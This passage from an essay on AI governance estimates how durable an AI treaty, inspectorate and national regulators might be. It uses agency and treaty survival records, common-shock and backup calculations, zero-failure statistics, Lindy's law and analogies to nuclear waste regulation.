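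Treaty terms could partly allow for this. A treaty drafted in an emergency could run for five years and then renew automatically unless a large majority of members voted to end it. Governments would sign this more readily than a permanent treaty, and its limits would not lapse, as New START's did, merely because relations were bad when the renewal date arrived.

### When limits last too long

The more durable a treaty is, the longer its mistakes last. If Brazil and Colombia had won a permanent coffee agreement, farmers in Africa would have been stuck with quotas based on the market of 1962. A permanent AI treaty could do the same on a larger scale. If it let the leading countries keep their existing systems but forbade others to build equivalents, it would preserve an advantage that came partly from starting early. If the danger had passed, everyone would also lose any medicines and other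 benefits the forbidden systems could have produced.

How long to accept such losses depends on the chance $p$ that the danger remains. Let $r$ be the yearly chance of catastrophe if the danger remains and the limits end, $L$ the loss from a catastrophe, and $K$ the cost of keeping the limits for another year. Keeping them is worthwhile if

$$p\,r\,L>K$$

If $r$ is 1% and a catastrophe is a thousand times as bad as a year of limits, governments should keep the limits as long as the chance that the danger remains is above 10%. These numbers are invented too, but they show why supporters of a ban are willing to risk keeping it too long.

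The calculation changes if the enforcers are themselves dangerous. A body that could inspect every large data centre, close companies and authorise attacks on countries outside the treaty would be extraordinarily powerful, and a government that captured it could use AI to control people while denying them the means to resist. Ord counts a permanent, inescapable tyranny as an existential catastrophe. If keeping the limits brings a yearly chance $a$ of a loss as large as $L$, the condition becomes

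$$p\,r\,L>K+a\,L$$

If $a$ were only 0.1% and the other numbers stayed the same, the chance that the danger remains would have to exceed 20%, rather than 10%, to justify keeping the limits. If $a$ were 1%, no value of $p$ could justify keeping them. People who agree on the arithmetic can therefore still disagree about the treaty, depending on whether they fear AI or governments more.

Some permanent rules restrain power instead of concentrating it. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The United Nations Human Rights Committee replied that North Korea could not leave, because the rights belong to the people living in the country, and a change of government doesn't take them away. Helfer reports that most commentators have since applied this view to other human rights treaties without exit clauses.

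An AI treaty would contain both restraints and enforcement powers. A ban on building superintelligence restrains governments as well as companies, so there is a case for making it hard to leave. The powers to search, seize and attack are easier to abuse, and drafters could make them expire unless members regularly renewed them. However, the ban could then remain in force after the powers needed to enforce it had expired.

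## Turning the records into a probability that protection holds

A treaty determines which bodies have to keep working, such as an international inspectorate and a regulator in each leading country. Before declaring the acute risk period over, an assessor would have to estimate the chance that all of them will keep working for as long as the danger lasts. Experts have published many forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability, but few, if any, of how long an agreement to restrain it would last. The assessor would therefore have to rely mainly on the records of older institutions.

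### One institution, step by step

For an American AI regulator that has to last thirty years, an obvious reference class is the US agencies founded since 1946, which ended at a rate of 3.9% a year. At that rate, the regulator's chance of lasting is $0.961^{30}$, or about 30%. At 0.5% a year, the chance would be 86%.

The next step is to adjust for the regulator's design. Agencies that Congress created by statute had 0.48 times the hazard of the others. The 3.9% average already includes statutory agencies, so multiplying it by 0.48 would understate their hazard. If half of the agencies in the data were statutory, a share chosen only for illustration, the hazard would be 2.5% for statutory agencies and 5.3% for the others. A statutory regulator would then have a 47% chance of lasting thirty years.

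Expected shocks need the same care. Agencies in the data spent 46% of their years under a president from the party that had not founded them, so the average already reflects ordinary changes of government. The assessor should adjust only for a future that looks unusual. Suppose the regulator's opponents seem likely to hold the presidency for 20 of the thirty years instead of the usual 14. The 2.5% hazard splits into about 1.9% in friendly years and 3.2% in hostile ones, which gives

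$$(1-0.019)^{10}\times(1-0.032)^{20}\approx 43\%$$

That is the chance that the regulator still exists. If 42% of surviving bodies no longer did their job, as with Gray's trade organisations, the chance that the regulator both existed and worked would be about 25%.

The multiples are uncertain too. Hazard models assume that every agency will close eventually, but some may never close. To see how much this mattered, Lewis added copies of his data in which the surviving agencies closed after another 10, 30, 50 or 100 years. The estimated effects of fixed features, such as having a statute, shrank but remained statistically significant. A statute may therefore protect an agency somewhat less than the factor of 0.48 implies.

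The choice of reference class usually matters more than these adjustments. International organisations ended without a successor at about 0.7% a year, which gives an 81% chance of lasting thirty years. The thirty-year chance is 59% for the nine arms-control treaties, 30% for US agencies, and 3% for the AI arrangements made since 2023. Someone who chose the class after seeing these figures could justify almost any conclusion.

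A better method is to choose the class beforehand, according to what could end the new body. A treaty that denies states a military advantage belongs with arms control, and a regulator that a new president could dismantle belongs with national agencies. If two classes seem to fit equally well, the assessor should average their survival probabilities rather than their hazards. For the arms-control treaties and the US agencies, averaging the survival probabilities gives about a 44% chance of lasting thirty years, while averaging the hazards gives 42%. The difference is larger over a century, 9% against less than 6%, because a body that survives that long probably belonged to the more durable class.

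### Several institutions at once

Suppose protection requires a treaty, an inspectorate and a national regulator, each with a 60% chance of lasting. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three last is $0.6^3$, or 22%. If each had a 90% chance of lasting, the joint chance would be 73%.

Their failures would probably not be independent. A war between the leading powers, for example, could end all three. Let $c$ be the chance of such a common shock, and suppose that the bodies otherwise fail independently. To keep each body's overall chance at 60%, its chance of surviving without the shock has to be $q=0.6/(1-c)$. The chance that all three survive is then

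$$(1-c)\,q^3$$

and the chance that at least one survives is

$$(1-c)\left[1-(1-q)^3\right]$$

| Chance of a common shock | All three survive | At least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22% | 94% |
| 20% | 34% | 79% |
| 30% | 44% | 70% |
| 40% | 60% | 60% |

When protection needs all three bodies, it's better for them to fail together than at different times, because the first failure ends the protection. When any one of them would be enough, it's worse for them to fail together. Dung and Mai (2025) make this second point about technical AI safety methods in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten would fail together only once in ten billion cases. If they always failed under the same conditions, they would fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them would add nothing.

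The figures in the table apply only if the 60% already allows for the shock. If the assessor took that figure from a calm period, a 20% chance of a shock still has to be included, which lowers each body's chance to 48% and the joint chance from 22% to 17%.

Dung and Mai distinguish failures specific to one kind of safeguard from failures that many safeguards share, and they worry more about the shared ones. Two of their examples apply equally to institutions: developers or governments may become unwilling to make the sacrifices safety requires, or AI may suddenly become much more capable. A government no longer willing to make those sacrifices could leave the treaty and cut its own regulator's budget in the same month. A sudden advance could make the computing thresholds in every national law obsolete at once.

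### Backups and successors

A backup is a second body able to do the same job. If one of the three bodies has an independent backup with the same 60% chance of lasting, the chance that at least one of the pair lasts is 84%, and the joint chance rises from 22% to 30%. Backing up all three raises it to 59%. But if there is a 20% chance of a shock that would destroy every original and backup, the joint chance cannot exceed 80%, however many backups there are.

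Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable safeguard if it fails under different conditions from the rest. The same holds for inspectorates. Suppose the main one has a 60% chance of lasting. Adding a second with the same chance doesn't help if both depend on the same governments and the second fails whenever the first does. Adding an independent one with only a 30% chance raises the chance that at least one lasts to 72%. Monitoring by countries outside the main agreement, or by chip makers, might be independent enough to serve as the second safeguard, even if it were less thorough.

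Succession also helps, but only if the successor starts work within the breakout time. Suppose that a share $s$ of failures leads to a replacement that quickly. At a constant hazard, the chance that protection continues rises from $S$ to

$$S^{\,1-s}$$

If half of all failures led to a replacement within the breakout time, the chance that one body's protection holds would rise from 60% to 77%, and the chance that all three bodies' protection holds would rise from 22% to 46%. Roughly half of the international organisations that ended had a successor or merged with another body, but some handovers took decades. If only a tenth of failures led to a replacement in time, the chance for all three would be 25%.

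Dung and Mai also recommend keeping safety methods in reserve for when conditions change. A reserve treaty text or a trained group of inspectors could increase $s$, though it would not make the existing institutions last longer.

### What a quiet record proves

An AI body that has never failed may seem to need no reference class. But if its yearly hazard is $h$, it has a chance of $(1-h)^n$ of getting through $n$ years without failing. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $h$ gives

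$$h=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

The record is compatible with hazards up to $h$ at 95% confidence, meaning that a body with any higher hazard would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of such a clean record.

| Institution-years without failure | Highest compatible yearly hazard | Chance of lasting 30 years at that hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | practically 0 |
| 10 | 26% | 0.01% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 5% |
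| 100 | 3% | 41% |
| 850 | 0.35% | 90% |

Doctors use a shortcut, $3/n$, for the same problem. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who were reporting new operations with no deaths. The shortcut is accurate only when $n$ is above 30. For ten quiet years it gives 30% instead of 26%.

The last row shows how little any AI body could prove from its own history. Records from several bodies can be added together, but 85 bodies observed for the same ten calm years would not provide 850 years of independent evidence, because a war that would have ended many of them had only ten years to happen.

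Combining the limits for several bodies creates a different problem, because it can overstate the risk. Suppose three bodies have each worked for ten years, so each could have a yearly hazard as high as 26%. Combining these limits gives a 59% yearly chance that at least one fails. But none of the three has failed in those ten years, and that shared record limits the chance to 26%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that pessimism compounds in this way when people combine such figures.

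A limit of 26% is also a poor estimate of the hazard, and treating it as one can lead to a bad decision. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, give the example of Smith's newborn daughter, the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme after about 13,000 negative results. The shortcut put the false-positive rate at no more than 0.023%. Using that upper limit as the actual rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. Including information from medical experts raised the estimate to 5.3%. Assuming a high false-positive rate was meant to be cautious, but it made a serious illness look less likely.

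An assessor could make a similar mistake when comparing a treaty that has worked for ten years with an untried replacement. If the assessor assigned the old treaty a hazard of 26% and the new one 3.9% from a reference class, the new one would look far safer, even though only the old one has a record of working.

Winkler and colleagues recommend starting from what people already know about similar cases. A beta distribution can express that knowledge as if the assessor had already seen $a$ failures in $a+b$ years. After $n$ more years without a failure, the expected hazard for the next year is

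$$\frac{a}{a+b+n}$$

| Earlier evidence counts as | Expected hazard at first | After 10 quiet years | Chance of then lasting 30 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 25 years | 4% | 2.9% | 53% |
| 10 failures in 250 years | 4% | 3.8% | 33% |

Both rows start from an average of 4%, close to the rate for US agencies. The upper row suits an assessor who thinks agencies differ greatly and so learns a lot about this one from its ten good years, while the lower row suits an assessor who thinks agencies are much alike. The spread in Lewis's data between protected commissions and small executive offices supports the first view, at least for American agencies.

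An estimate that leaves out earlier knowledge still depends on the statistician's choice of starting assumption. Winkler and colleagues compared several that statisticians use when they want to add as little information as possible. After ten trials without a failure, these gave upper limits on the hazard ranging from almost zero to 23.8%.

### Whether old records apply

Institutions can fail for several reasons, and the most likely ones can change over time. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni thinks that since the Cold War, competition between a growing number of international organisations has become more likely than geopolitical conflict to end them. A failure rate averaged over two centuries therefore combines causes that may matter in different proportions for AI institutions. Governments founded several overlapping AI bodies within three years, so competition could matter early.

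A yearly hazard also assumes that each year brings about as much change as past years did. If AI packed thirty years of economic and military change into ten, a regulator with a 67% chance of lasting those ten years at the old pace might have only about a 30% chance. But parliaments and elections run on their own schedules, so hazards that come from changes of government might rise much less.

Some people expect anything that has lasted a long time to last much longer, a pattern known as Lindy's law. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), an astronomy paper on how long signs of alien technology might last, states it as

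$$E[X-L\mid X\ge L]=aL$$

where $X$ is the total lifetime, $L$ is the present age and $a$ is a positive constant. The expected remaining life is thus proportional to the present age. It follows that the chance of lasting another $t$ years is

$$\left(\frac{L}{L+t}\right)^{(1+a)/a}$$

With $a=1$, a forty-year-old institution has a 33% chance of lasting another thirty years, and a three-year-old one has less than a 1% chance. The rule probably underestimates young agencies' chances of survival. It gives a three-year-old office a 9% chance of reaching age ten, while Lewis's later model implies 61% for a small executive office. It also implies that an agency's risk of closure falls from the start, whereas Carpenter and Lewis found some evidence that the risk rises at first.

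### If AI changes how long institutions last

Future AI might make institutions last far longer than any in the historical record. *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, could make this possible. Digital storage with error correction could preserve a detailed description of an institution's goals indefinitely. AI systems that reliably pursued those goals could then replace human officials, who may retire, change their minds or seek promotion. The paper argues that such an institution could last for millions of years or more if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

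Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* compares this to letting the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton decide what the US Constitution means, instead of the Supreme Court. It adds that death has always limited how long any group's values could dominate, but digital minds would not age and could be copied exactly. Constructivists and organisational theorists explain durability by the habits and interests of human staff, so their explanations would not apply directly to such an institution.

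This argument gives little support to an early safety declaration. An institution run by AGI would need AGI that people could trust to follow its instructions for a very long time, and once people knew how to build that, they wouldn't need to ban dangerous systems so strictly. Until then, the treaty would depend on ordinary governments and officials. The great powers would also have to agree to give the institution its authority, which is at least as hard as agreeing to a treaty. More limited AI could help sooner, for instance by searching satellite images for hidden data centres, but it could equally help a state to hide them.

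AI could also break institutions. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but extreme scenario in which human-level AGI concentrates the global economy in very few hands and destroys democratic and egalitarian institutions. A regulator created by an elected legislature might not survive that, even if the companies it regulated did.

These two possibilities don't cancel out. Suppose the ordinary records imply a 30% chance that protection holds. An assessor who gives a 10% chance to AI making the institutions almost permanent, and a 10% chance to AI destroying them, would then estimate about 34%. But that figure doesn't show that the extreme cases depend on who controls AI, and the records of postal unions and savings-bank regulators contain very little information about that.

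### How long nuclear regulators count on institutions

Regulators of radioactive waste have had to decide how far a safety case may rely on future institutions. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Institutional requirements*, a federal or state government must own the land where American companies bury low-level waste, and the owner or another agency must monitor the site and keep people out. But nobody may rely on these controls for more than 100 years. In June 2026, the commission's *NRC Proposes Major Update to Radioactive Waste Disposal Rules* (2026) announced a wider planned overhaul that would give more weight to risk analyses of individual sites.

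The 100-year cap requires a site's designer to explain what will keep people safe after the first century. It is not a forecast that controls will last that long. Some waste becomes less dangerous with time: the radioactivity of caesium-137 falls to about a tenth in 100 years. The danger from forbidden AI would not decay in this way, because better chips and algorithms would normally make it easier to build. A similar cap for AI would therefore probably need to be much shorter.

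The National Research Council's *Long-Term Institutional Management of U.S. Department of Energy Legacy Waste Sites* (2000) examined sites contaminated by nuclear weapons production. The Department of Energy expected that 109 of its 144 sites would never be clean enough for unrestricted use, and it intended to guard and monitor many of them indefinitely. The council found no convincing evidence that such measures stay reliable over the long term. It told planners to assume that many barriers and controls would eventually fail.

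The council preferred removing contamination to isolating it where possible. It also observed that officials thought long-term care was cheap because they left out the cost of its eventual failure. The equivalent for AI would be to use the time a treaty provides for safety research, and to include the harm from a possible lapse when comparing the costs of research and inspections.

### Tests that could support a declaration

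The required probability depends on what a lapse would do. Suppose people would accept at most a 1% chance of catastrophe over thirty years, and a lapse has a 10% chance of causing one. The protection then needs at least a 90% chance of lasting the thirty years. If it depends on three independent bodies all surviving, each can have at most about a 0.12% chance of failing in any year. Even in the 1980s, the calmest recent decade, international organisations ended without a successor at roughly twice that rate.

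Average rates are therefore unlikely to support a declaration by themselves. An assessor would need evidence that these particular institutions are much sturdier than average. Surviving severe strain would be better evidence than surviving calm years.

| Strain | What passing could mean |
|---|---|
| Opponents take over a leading government | Two years later, inspectors still have the staff, access and powers they had before |
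| A great power leaves or suspends cooperation | The others can still verify that it is not building forbidden systems, or can stop it within the breakout time |
| Several years pass without an incident | Governments keep paying for inspections after public fear has faded |
| Algorithms improve | Members lower the computing threshold before it loses its effect |
| Investigators run a harmless imitation of forbidden training | Inspectors find it without a tip-off |

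A simple calculation shows why a hostile government would be a useful test. Suppose an AI inspectorate is equally likely to be sturdy or fragile. A sturdy one has a 95% chance of working properly through a takeover by its opponents, and a fragile one has a 50% chance. If it passes once, the chance that it is sturdy rises from 50% to

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95+0.50}\approx 66\%$$

After three passes, the chance that the body is sturdy is 87%. Now suppose that in calm years a sturdy body has a 1% yearly hazard and a fragile one 5%. Surviving five calm years would raise the chance only to 55%. These inputs are invented, but passing a test is informative whenever fragile institutions would often fail it.

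No existing AI body has clearly passed the first test. The government that took office in Britain in 2024 was hardly hostile to the country's institute, and the American center lost permission to publish.

Enough tests could take a long time to accumulate, because only every second change of party in the White House brings in the party that opposed an agency's founders. At the pace of changes since 2000, three such takeovers would take about three decades. The limits would have to last that long before anybody could declare the danger over, with all the drawbacks of keeping them if the danger had already passed.

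Passing one test is also weak evidence that a body would survive other kinds of strain. The Danube commission's financial powers helped it survive a near-bankruptcy but not the loss of political support. A body might even pass because its officials avoided confronting the new government by choosing easy inspections. This is why a pass in the table requires the same access and powers as before, and why covert trials should continue under the new government.

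Requiring a great power to leave as a test would be reckless, because losing an indispensable country could cause the catastrophe. Passing the test with a less important country would show little about whether protection would hold without an indispensable one. Assessors could learn something from less dangerous events, such as a threat to leave, a suspension of inspections or a rehearsal in which officials have to locate a country's chips without its help. None of these would reproduce the pressure of a real exit.

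The opposing argument is that accepting a declaration without any such test means trusting institutions that have operated only while governments wanted them. Some of the tests are safe to require. Investigators can repeat covert trials every year, and a treaty's members can show they are able to lower a threshold. The only tests that require waiting are a change of government and a long quiet period.

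An assessor unwilling to wait could issue a statement with an expiry date, claiming only that protection is likely to hold until the next review. If three necessary bodies each had a 0.5% chance of failing each year, and their failures were independent, the chance that all three would last five years would be about 93%. The assessor could repeat the calculation with new evidence before the five years ended. This claim would be much weaker than a claim that the acute risk period was over.
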